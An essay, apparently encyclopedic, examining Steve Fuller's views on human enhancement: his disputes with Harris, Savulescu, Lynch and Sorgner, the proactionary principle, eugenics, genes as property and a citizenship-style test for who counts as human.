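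Suppose we value cognitive ability most. If pollution leaves the air short of oxygen, doctors might keep our descendants thinking clearly by giving them genes from an animal that copes with little oxygen. If conditions get worse, silicon may support a mind better than flesh. Each change preserves the ability we value, so an ableist has no reason to stop. But evolution gave us our abilities together, and people who assess each one separately can drop any they do not need. Fuller concludes that Harris has unwittingly made it permissible to eliminate human beings.

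The people who remained would suffer in another way. Someone now becomes disabled because of a fact about their body, but under ableism a person could become disabled because their body had stayed the same while everyone else's had improved. Fuller says that people would come to think of themselves as "always already disabled", constantly about to fall behind in a world that expects regular upgrades to the brain. He leaves open whether this would help the people we now call disabled or marginalize them further.

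Harris would reply that preferring enhanced children does not mean judging other lives to be worth less. That may be true of parents, but employers and neighbours also set standards. Rubin gives the example of cleanliness. Nearly everyone in Shakespeare's London smelled bad by our standards, but someone who lived that way today could lose their job and perhaps custody of their children. Standards could change this way without anyone despising people who didn't wash. Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, expects competition to have the same effect on parents, who will have no real choice about enhancement once unenhanced children stand no chance against enhanced ones.

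### Harris on human nature

Fuller attributes these supposed blind spots to a belief in a robust human nature, which he says Harris shares with Habermas, Sandel and other opponents. Harris's own words are strong evidence against this. He wrote, in a sentence Fuller himself quotes, that he could see no "powerful principled reasons to remain human" if we could create, or evolve into, something fundamentally better. Rubin quotes another passage, in which Harris says that improving the world may mean that our descendants "cease to be human" as we now understand the idea. Science 2.0's *Synthetic Sunshine and Synthetic Biology* (2008) advertised a lecture by Harris that would discuss "new and improved successors to humankind".

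Fuller also announced that he and Harris would meet in Warwick's annual sociology debate on 19 May 2008. Harris was to defend the motion that there is no scientific basis to the concept of humanity, and Fuller was to oppose it. A believer in a robust human nature would be unlikely to defend that motion, but opposing it does not commit Fuller to a fixed biological nature. In *Human Being=Homo Sapiens*, Fuller (2014) says that for most of recorded history most members of the species have not qualified as human, because "human" names an ideal that their lives fell short of.

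A weaker version of the charge still holds. Fuller notices that Harris's hardest cases involve people living indefinitely in roughly their present bodies, and that the cover of Harris's book shows a comic-book Superman's flexed arm. Health, intelligence and long life are goods for creatures like us. If our successors are to be very different, Harris needs some standard by which they would be better. He can't get one from his democratic presumption, because it leaves citizens to judge what is good for themselves.

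He does seem to have a standard in mind. He denies that the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would feed the brain any experiences its user wanted, would enhance anyone's life. This suggests he values more than pleasant feelings, but he does not say whether his other values would still apply to beings who were no longer human.

### Research as jury duty

Fuller complains that Harris doesn't see how radical enhancement is, but he exempts the end of the book, where Harris argues that people have a duty to serve as subjects in medical research. Fuller calls this ending "not bad".

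*Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, sets out his two arguments. The first is that we must prevent serious harm to others when we can, and research prevents a great deal of it. The second is that anyone who benefits from medicine without helping to test it is a free rider. The reply agrees that research is an important social good but argues that the duty to participate is imperfect, meaning that people have some latitude in when and how they fulfil it.

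Harris goes further in *I doveri della società nei confronti della scienza*, saying that the obligation "may even be mandatory". He has compared compulsory participation with taxation, jury duty and seat belts, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. He also proposed amending the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human subjects, to state that some important research is mandatory. Fuller also makes the comparison with jury service. He thinks that if taking part in enhancement research had the same standing, the public might feel more goodwill towards work that is bound to unsettle their sense of who they are.

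But some research subjects risk their health, which jurors rarely do. Rubin also worries about people who cannot consent. Harris would prefer volunteers who can consent and would never force anyone who resists, but he would use people who can't consent when a study can't be done without them. Rubin points out that patients with advanced dementia may be unable to resist.

Neither of Harris's arguments transfers easily to enhancement, which is where Fuller wants to use them. The duty to prevent serious harm is a much better reason to join a trial of a cancer drug than a trial of a drug that sharpens healthy people's memories. And someone who wants no enhancement, and takes none, is not free riding on the people who test it. Fuller's own argument, that participation would build public goodwill, gives governments a reason to encourage participation but doesn't show that anyone has a duty to take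 part.

### Savulescu and the best child

Harris and Savulescu are allies on most of these questions. In March 2008 they responded together to Sandel's book in a video discussion between Oxford and Harvard, available as a recording through IEET's *Ethics, Biotechnology, and the Future of Human Nature* (2008). Savulescu's best-known contribution, procreative beneficence, concerns selecting a child, whereas many of Harris's examples concern improving one.

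In Savulescu's original example, a couple has two embryos from in vitro fertilisation. Tests find nothing wrong with the first, but the second has a predisposition to asthma. He thinks the couple should implant the first, and that the same reasoning applies to any gene that affects how well a life is likely to go, including genes for intelligence. Choosing the second embryo would not wrong the resulting child, because that child could not have existed without the predisposition. But the couple would have ignored a reason to bring about a better life.

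Savulescu does not want the state to enforce this. He says, in a remark quoted on IAI's profile page *Julian Savulescu*, that screening for Down's syndrome is already a form of eugenics but one "based on choice". He even defends the right of parents to choose a child with a disability.

Sparrow doubts that Savulescu or Harris can consistently combine this freedom with the aim of maximising welfare. If we can rank lives by their expected welfare, then in any environment one embryo will nearly always be the best. All parents should then try to have the same sort of child, even if that means using another couple's embryo. The environment also includes other people's prejudices. In a racist society a child with lighter skin may have better prospects, and in a sexist one a boy may, so parents would have reason to choose accordingly. Savulescu answers that we should respond to injustice by changing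 society, not genes. Sparrow replies that this asks parents to give up some of their child's welfare for a social goal, which is how the old eugenicists thought.

Sparrow then argues that, for a consequentialist, reproductive freedom depends on whether coercing parents would do more harm than it prevents. Harris and Savulescu can say that parents who decline to select harm nobody, since a different choice would have produced a different child. But in a welfare state, other taxpayers share the costs if that child needs more help. And if a genetic change gave partial resistance to an infectious disease, families who refused it would endanger everyone else, as families who refuse vaccines do now. Sparrow concedes that coercion may usually do more harm than it prevents. Harris describes his approach in his CV as "broadly libertarian - consequentialist", but on Sparrow's argument those two commitments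 can conflict.

In a 2009 article, Savulescu and Guy Kahane denied that procreative beneficence has to rest on consequentialism. Sparrow finds this unconvincing, because other moral theories rarely require anyone to maximise. Sparrow's argument about taxes should also trouble Fuller, who wants the welfare state to cover the risks of enhancement, because a state that pools more costs has more reason to care what each family decides.

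Fuller names Savulescu only in passing, in his review of Sorgner's book. He says that endorsements from Savulescu and the literary critic Katherine Hayles led him to expect a radical argument, but that he found a fairly conservative one. He did not apply his 2004 argument about genetic markers to procreative beneficence, but it fits well, since the embryo with a predisposition to asthma might have grown into someone who never had an attack. Savulescu could answer that the healthy people such screening rules out would never have existed and so would have missed nothing, and that others would have lived in their place.

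### Moral bioenhancement

Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson later argued, most fully in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that people need to become morally better by biological means. Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* (2014) lists global warming, weapons of mass destruction and even liberal democracy among the dangers that concern them. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* reconstructs Persson and Savulescu's argument. A few people want to cause destruction on a huge scale, and it is easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of knowledge and so bring the means of destruction within reach sooner. Persson and Savulescu conclude that cognitive enhancement should not go ahead unless research into moral enhancement accompanies it. Drugs such as oxytocin,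 or genetic treatments, might strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness.

Harris, borrowing from Milton, objected that people can't act autonomously without the "freedom to fall". He added that anger is sometimes the right response to wrongdoing, so a drug that dulled it could make people morally worse. He thought moral improvement must consist largely of better thinking. He also cited the eradication of smallpox as evidence that people can do good on a vast scale.

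Persson and Savulescu discussed freedom using an imaginary "God machine" that steps in only when someone chooses to act immorally. Sparrow replies in *Better living through chemistry* that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them, because someone else has the power to interfere, just as a slave is unfree even under a kindly master.

Fuller comes closest to this dispute in *Transhumanism as the Heir of Ethical Modernism* (Fuller, 2015), an essay on moral philosophy that does not name Savulescu. He argues that Kant and Bentham both saw morality as something people legislate for themselves. He takes Kant's principle that "ought implies can" to mean that we must become people who are able to do what ethics requires, whereas philosophers usually take it to mean that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He points out that Bentham and his followers were willing to use mechanical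 procedures to calculate utility when the calculations proved too taxing for human minds, and he counts these utilitarians among the precursors of today's talk of moral enhancement through drugs and genes.

Fuller therefore has no objection in principle to altering people for moral ends. But in the same essay he says that our willingness to take responsibility for an action makes it ethical, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that corrects our choices for us. He and Savulescu also differ over risk, though Fuller does not make the comparison. Persson and Savulescu would hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement could keep pace with it, and Fuller rejects that kind of precaution.

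## Fuller's alternative: public risk-taking and a wider idea of the human

Fuller ends his 2009 paper with recommendations that he calls very general but good enough to meet a deadline. They are still his plainest account of what should replace both a ban on enhancement and a private market in it. In later work he added a philosophy of risk and widened the idea of who counts as human, until belonging to our species no longer gave anyone a special claim.

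### Enhancement as a public service

Fuller advises governments to assume that many of the promised technologies will arrive, though perhaps in a weaker form. At a minimum, he thinks states should stop a market in them from making existing inequalities worse. He would prefer states to bring enhancements quickly into their welfare systems, so that a memory treatment, for example, would be publicly provided like a childhood vaccine. States would then monitor the effects of widespread use and restrict access outside the welfare system.

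Fuller wants to avoid what happened with cosmetic surgery, which began with surgeons repairing war injuries and then grew in a consumer market with little regulation. In a footnote he praises an article by Anjan Chatterjee, a clinician at the University of Pennsylvania, that draws lessons for brain enhancement from this history.

Fuller thinks risk is a more serious obstacle to this plan than the natural law objection. He says rules protecting volunteers in clinical trials only postpone the question of when an enhancement is safe enough for everyone, and he doubts it will ever have a clear answer. He expects major failures, so he thinks states will have to provide "some sort of welfare safety net or insurance", because they will be encouraging people to take the risks.

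This answers his old complaint that bioliberals leave each family to deal with the results of its choices alone. But he doesn't say what the insurance would pay for, or how long officials should wait before adopting a treatment. Restricting private access would also be difficult, since people who can afford to will travel to clinics abroad.

### Hope instead of fear

In 2004 Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle, which starts from the freedom to innovate and calls for weighing what is lost by holding a technology back as well as the danger of releasing it. Fuller and Lipińska (2014), in *The proactionary imperative*, turned the principle into a political programme. They present the choice between precaution and proaction as the defining ideological divide of this century.

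Under the precautionary principle, governments should hold back an innovation that might do serious harm, even if the evidence is uncertain. In an article reprinted as the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller traces it to a German forestry rule that each generation should leave the next as much wood as it had. Most accounts date the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, but the forestry rule illustrates the assumption Fuller dislikes, that our descendants will need what we need. He would rather leave them a range of options.

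Fuller does not want to abolish precaution. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he says that the proactionary principle should be the default and that anyone who wants caution in a particular case should have to justify it. He thinks European Union law does roughly the reverse.

In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) blames John Rawls for the timidity of welfare states. Rawls thought that people behind his veil of ignorance would make sure that the worst position was tolerable, even if this limited how well anyone could do. Fuller says this bases our response to uncertainty on fear. He had used the veil himself against Habermas, but that is consistent with his criticism of Rawls, because someone can accept the veil and still expect people behind it to take more risks. The economist John Harsanyi, for instance, argued that they would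 aim for the best average outcome.

Fuller's preferred image of humanity is a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but can absorb the losses. He argues that people's values adapt to successful innovations, citing the car as an example. Its opponents were right about pollution and our separation from nature, but later generations grew up valuing speed and convenience. Catalytic converters and tighter laws dealt with the worst of the damage.

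The car is a more awkward example than he admits, because its victims do not adapt. Lead from petrol harmed children for decades before governments forced it out, and road crashes still kill more than a million people a year. It is also somewhat circular to ask people whether a technology that has shaped them was worth having, particularly if it works on the brain.

His most radical claim is that a life has value beyond being lived. He thinks risk-takers who are harmed or killed should receive recognition and have their legacy kept alive. He accepts that this would require rethinking the social safety net, and says that proactionaries want a world in which people "are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions". That is hard to reconcile with the insurance he recommended in 2009. He also calls for more generous compensation, so the most charitable reading is that the state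 would allow the accident and pay for it afterwards, though this would do little for someone who had died.

### One implant under three policies

Suppose a company develops an implant that greatly improves memory but gives one user in 500 epilepsy. Nobody knows about the epilepsy yet.

Under a ban, the regulator decides for everyone. People who obey it come to no harm, but they never find out what they could have remembered. Some people have the operation abroad and a few return with seizures, but nobody collects their records, so others learn very little from their injuries.

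If enhancement is a private choice, the buyer and the clinic decide whether to go ahead. An injured buyer bears the loss unless a court finds the company at fault. The company owns the data and has a reason to keep bad results quiet. Rich people are the first to get both the benefits, such as better memory, and the side effects, such as epilepsy.

In Fuller's scheme, officials decide early on to offer the implant through the health service, and individuals decide whether to accept. If 100,000 do, about 200 will develop epilepsy. The state compensates them, monitors everyone else and publishes what it learns. Some proactionaries plan to run risky experiments on ships outside territorial waters, and Fuller likewise says this plan will live up to its scientific aspirations only if every result, good or bad, enters the public domain. But the volunteers would sign private contracts, and in 2009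 Fuller wanted to restrict this sort of access outside the welfare system.

Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that no amount of laboratory work, simulation or clinical testing can replace what people learn from acting in the real world. The implant example partly supports his view, because a trial with 300 volunteers would have about a 55 per cent chance of producing no cases of epilepsy. However, a trial with 1,500 would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one case, and it would injure about three people instead of 200. Fuller's argument is stronger for harms that take ten years to appear, or that arise only when people combine several enhancements. Those harms are a good reason to keep monitoring a treatment after its release, as drug regulators already do, but they don't show that the release should come sooner.

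The bioethicist Carl Elliott asked who would be taking these risks, and in what circumstances. In a largely favourable review, *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, Scalambrino (2014) quotes Elliott's complaint that the book shows little awareness of how its plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. Elliott referred to the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men for forty years and withheld treatment. Fuller's scheme differs in principle because he wants willing participants. But if the state pays or honours volunteers, the people with the fewest alternatives will be the most likely to come forward.

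David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, similarly object that the book invites everyone to steer research by investing their money and biology, even though people have very unequal information about science. They also think it puts too much faith in knowing, risk-taking entrepreneurs. The unequal information is a serious problem on Fuller's own terms, because he proposes to measure progress by how "freely and knowledgeably" people accept greater risks.

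Fuller's answer is education and open data. A proactionary welfare state would teach people about the risks they already run. When Facebook manipulated the news feeds of about 700,000 users to study their emotions, Fuller thought the problem was mainly rhetorical. He guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if the company had promised them the results in terms they could understand. He may be right, but Facebook could have asked users whether they would welcome it.

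### Lynch on sacrifice

William Lynch, a historian of science who admires Fuller's early work, thinks that this attitude to risk depends on a theological mistake. Theodicy tries to reconcile a good God with the existence of evil, usually by finding a purpose for suffering in a larger plan. Lynch (2016) argues in *Social Epistemology Transformed* that Fuller applies this reasoning to human progress, so that almost any injury can count as a lesson on the way to something better. Lynch expects a few people to gain new powers while many others suffer from the chemicals and failed treatments that made those powers possible. He would keep precautionary protections for health and the environment.

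Fuller (2016), in *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*, accepts much of this description and defends the theodicy. If evil is a kind of error, he says, we can try to prevent it, or we can let it happen and then use it. Learning normally involves using errors first and trying to prevent them afterwards. He also denies that compassion is a virtue in itself, because it can give people a false sense of security. He calls humanity's progress a "bold hypothesis", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and says that the longer we beat the odds, the more likely it is that we know what we are doing.

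This does not really answer Lynch. A scientist who proposes a bold hypothesis risks being wrong, whereas a patient who tests one may lose her health so that others can learn. Fuller nearly admits this at the end of his reply, when he says that if someone else gains most from seeing my vulnerability, that person is in a position to exploit me. He has employers and Google in mind, but a government running a large enhancement programme would be in the same position.

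### The right to change what you are

Transhumanists often defend enhancement by appealing to morphological freedom, the claimed right to alter one's own body. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, Fuller (2016) examines the version in the Transhumanist Bill of Rights by Zoltan Istvan, then a US presidential candidate. Istvan claimed that people have a right to be as they wish, provided that others can do the same.

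Fuller thinks this undermines one of liberalism's foundations, even though it sounds like ordinary liberalism. On his reading, John Locke assumed that people have different strengths but are about equally capable and vulnerable overall. They need each other equally, which gives them a reason to agree on common rules. If some people can redesign themselves, this rough equality may disappear.

Fuller thinks that morphological freedom has more in common with the welfare state. A state that runs an insurance system plans for what its citizens might become as well as for what they are now, since healthy people may fall ill and rich people may become poor. This encourages citizens to identify with positions other than their own. Someone who values morphological freedom likewise cares more about what she could become than about remaining the same person. Fuller suggests that this explains why Istvan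 campaigned for a universal basic income, which would give people some capital for experimenting with themselves and, a bit like bankruptcy law, let them recover from a failure.

The comparison breaks down over permanent injuries such as epilepsy, which a court cannot discharge as it can a debt. Fuller recognises that some experiments will leave people disabled, and asks, without answering, how such a society could share its resources justly. He also faces the difficulty with solidarity that Sandel raised, because it is unclear why people who had redesigned themselves would still identify with those who had not.

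### Genes as capital, and eugenics

Fuller describes morphological freedom, in terms he thinks Marx would have recognised, as a wish "for humans to exist as capital already does". Capital keeps its value while changing its form, as when an investor sells a factory and buys shares. Fuller and Lipińska apply this idea to genes. As Scalambrino explains, they want the law to recognise genes as property, because otherwise companies can exploit them without breaking any rule. They propose "hedgenetics", a collective right to own genes combined with a duty to look after them. For example, if many families in one valley carried a variant that protects against heart disease, they would own the rights to it together and share the proceeds from any drug a company made with it.

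The proposal conflicts with United States law, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent a natural gene merely by isolating it. Scalambrino warns that governments might turn genes into property but never give them to the people who carry them. David and Meredith find it paradoxical to call genes intellectual property if collective ownership puts them in the public domain to keep companies out. But they credit the book with trying to bring fairness into a movement that usually trusts the market to provide it.

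Fuller and Lipińska also want to recover "the science of eugenics", as one of their chapter titles puts it. "Yes, this is eugenics," they write of their programme, which they distinguish from both authoritarian eugenics and a free market in designer babies. Fuller's model is the biologist Julian Huxley, whom he credits with the word "transhumanism". Fuller's *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura* describes Huxley as someone who supported eugenics in order to experiment with humanity's untapped potential and did not use it to defend racial prejudice.

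In his reply to Lynch, Fuller compares a good eugenicist with a good voter. He thinks responsible citizens, who already ask which policies would benefit everyone, could also ask what sort of people should live in their society. Better genetic data would help them make these decisions for themselves. He says the Nazi atrocities cloud our judgement of this idea, and concedes that even the eugenicists of the welfare state had crude notions of ability and disability, which led to "unfortunate policies". He still thinks that ethics is moving in this direction and that the change will be for the better.

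Those policies deserve more attention than Fuller gives them, because they are the nearest precedent for his own scheme. Social democratic Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure, while building one of the world's most generous welfare states. In 1999 parliament agreed to compensate the victims. So a state that shared risks generously also decided whose children would be a burden. David and Meredith accept that some eugenics might be liberating, but they point out that people still disagree about which kinds would be.

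The science has problems too. *God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, accuses the book of genetic determinism. Thousands of genes affect traits such as intelligence, and changing them may have unwanted effects. Fuller himself gave enthusiasts a similar warning in 2009. The post also points out that the book says very little about protecting children. Parents who alter an embryo are taking a risk with somebody else's future, which was what worried Habermas.

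### Earning human status

Fuller's case for state support depends on who belongs to the community that the state serves. In his Edge essay, he argues that being a member of *Homo sapiens* may be neither sufficient nor necessary for being human. His model is citizenship in a republic, where people recognise each other as equals with mutual rights and duties. Native-born citizens have no privilege over those who earned their place, and traditionally they too had to prove themselves through national service.

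Fuller extends his wider idea of the human to animals and machines. Animal rights campaigners point out that apes and some sea mammals can pursue long-term goals, but Fuller complains that the campaigners ask only for these animals to be protected from harm. If they were sincere about rights, he says, they would support "uplift", the novelist David Brin's word for giving other creatures the abilities they need to live with us as equals. Fuller's "Welfare State 2.0" would fund gene therapy or prosthetics for this purpose. He regards compulsory schooling and childhood vaccination as earlier forms of uplift that governments provided only to humans.

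Candidates would have to pass a successor to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. Fuller likes this model because it ignores what the candidate is made of. The society a candidate wanted to join would set the criteria, and admission would come in stages, as it does for countries joining the European Union. In a later essay for the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, *Who are ‘You’ in the Future of Humanity?*, he adds that the judges would have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

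In his paper on morphological freedom, Fuller considers some odd consequences of the idea. Living brains use much less energy than computers, so simulating one person per machine would be wasteful. A thousand simulated people sharing a computer might cost about as much as one living person, but they might gradually acquire one another's memories. Fuller wonders how such beings would vote, and suggests a rule based on the British music charts, which then counted 100 streams as one download. People who existed only as "streams" would have to band together to have a say.

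Other transhumanists would admit fewer newcomers. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, defends the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings but wants "a strict immigration policy for machine minds", because he fears that people would end up under a power they could not understand. Fuller also uses the comparison with immigration, but he recommends an open door, provided that candidates pass a test and go through a period of monitoring.

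### The quarrel with Sorgner

This wider idea of the human explains why Fuller found Stefan Sorgner's *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* too conservative. In his review, Fuller calls Sorgner's position "cishuman", a word he modelled on "cisgender" to describe the view that only a being born as *Homo sapiens* can be human. Sorgner accepts genetic changes and implanted chips but doubts that anyone could live on as a digital upload, so his enhanced people remain members of our species or become its biological successors. Fuller says this would have suited Huxley but not the people who revived transhumanism in the 1990s, many of whom hoped to move from carbon to silicon.

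Sorgner treats transhumanist talk of immortality as a metaphor. Fuller replies that serious scientists have taken the idea literally. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Claude Bernard made the conquest of death a goal for medicine. Fuller argues that research keeps changing what people consider possible, and that "a shut door need not be locked". But some things are impossible, and we can't tell which ones from the history of science.

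Lynch objects to the attitude behind the hope. He thinks Fuller's transhumanism rejects the body and forgets how much our thinking depends on our physical and social surroundings. In *Zombie Epistemology*, Lynch (2021) says that treating the earth, our bodies or our brains as disposable helped to cause our present problems, although he credits Fuller with trying to get past obstacles to a collective plan. Fuller's calculation about brains and computers shows that he does take physical limits into account, but he regards them as constraints to manage, while Lynch thinks they are part of what we are.

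Sorgner wants a European welfare state that collects health data on a scale comparable to China's, provides personalised care and still protects privacy. Fuller doesn't find the aim especially utopian, but he thinks the administration it would need is "incredibly utopian". This criticism also applies to Fuller's own scheme, because a state cannot monitor the mass use of enhancements without collecting a great deal of information about their users.

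Fuller's last complaint is that Sorgner treats cyborgs as still human and doesn't take seriously the possibility that a person born human could become something else. The artist Neil Harbisson, for example, has an antenna in his skull that turns light into sound. It began as a remedy for a congenital disability, but he now campaigns for cyborg rights as something separate from human rights.

### Writing humans out of existence

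In 2009 Fuller warned that Harris's argument led to "a license to write us out of existence". Five years later he said that a being did not need to belong to our species to count as human. These positions are compatible because the warning was about ableists, who improve one ability at a time and never have to ask whether the result is still a person. Fuller's citizenship test is whether a whole being can live with others as an equal. A machine with a perfect memory and no sense of obligation would satisfy the ableist but fail the test. The test also answers a question Fuller raised in 2009, which was how anyone could tell whether a being made of very different material was human enough to deserve the value we place on humans.

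Morphological freedom is harder to reconcile with the warning. Fuller says that transhumanists care more about extending particular capacities, such as memory or lifespan, than about whether the enhanced person is still the same. He criticized Harris for this piecemeal approach. If "us" means *Homo sapiens*, his republic offers no protection, since it could continue after our species died out.

The test also creates a problem for people alive now. In 2004 Fuller wanted every member of the species to take part in the human project as an equal. But if everyone has to earn human status, a baby has not earned it yet and a person with advanced dementia may have lost it. The Edge essay describes protection from harm as the kind of right that "a child or a disabled person might enjoy", and contrasts it with full citizenship. Welfare State 2.0 would help candidates meet the standard, but Fuller does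 not say what it would owe those who never could.

Fuller is more worried about people who could be enhanced but would rather not be. He told the Breakthrough Institute that the treatment of those who choose to remain unenhanced is a bigger threat to our sense of humanity than unemployment caused by robots. They would still expect the dignity that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants them at birth, but Fuller's republic would not grant it on that basis.
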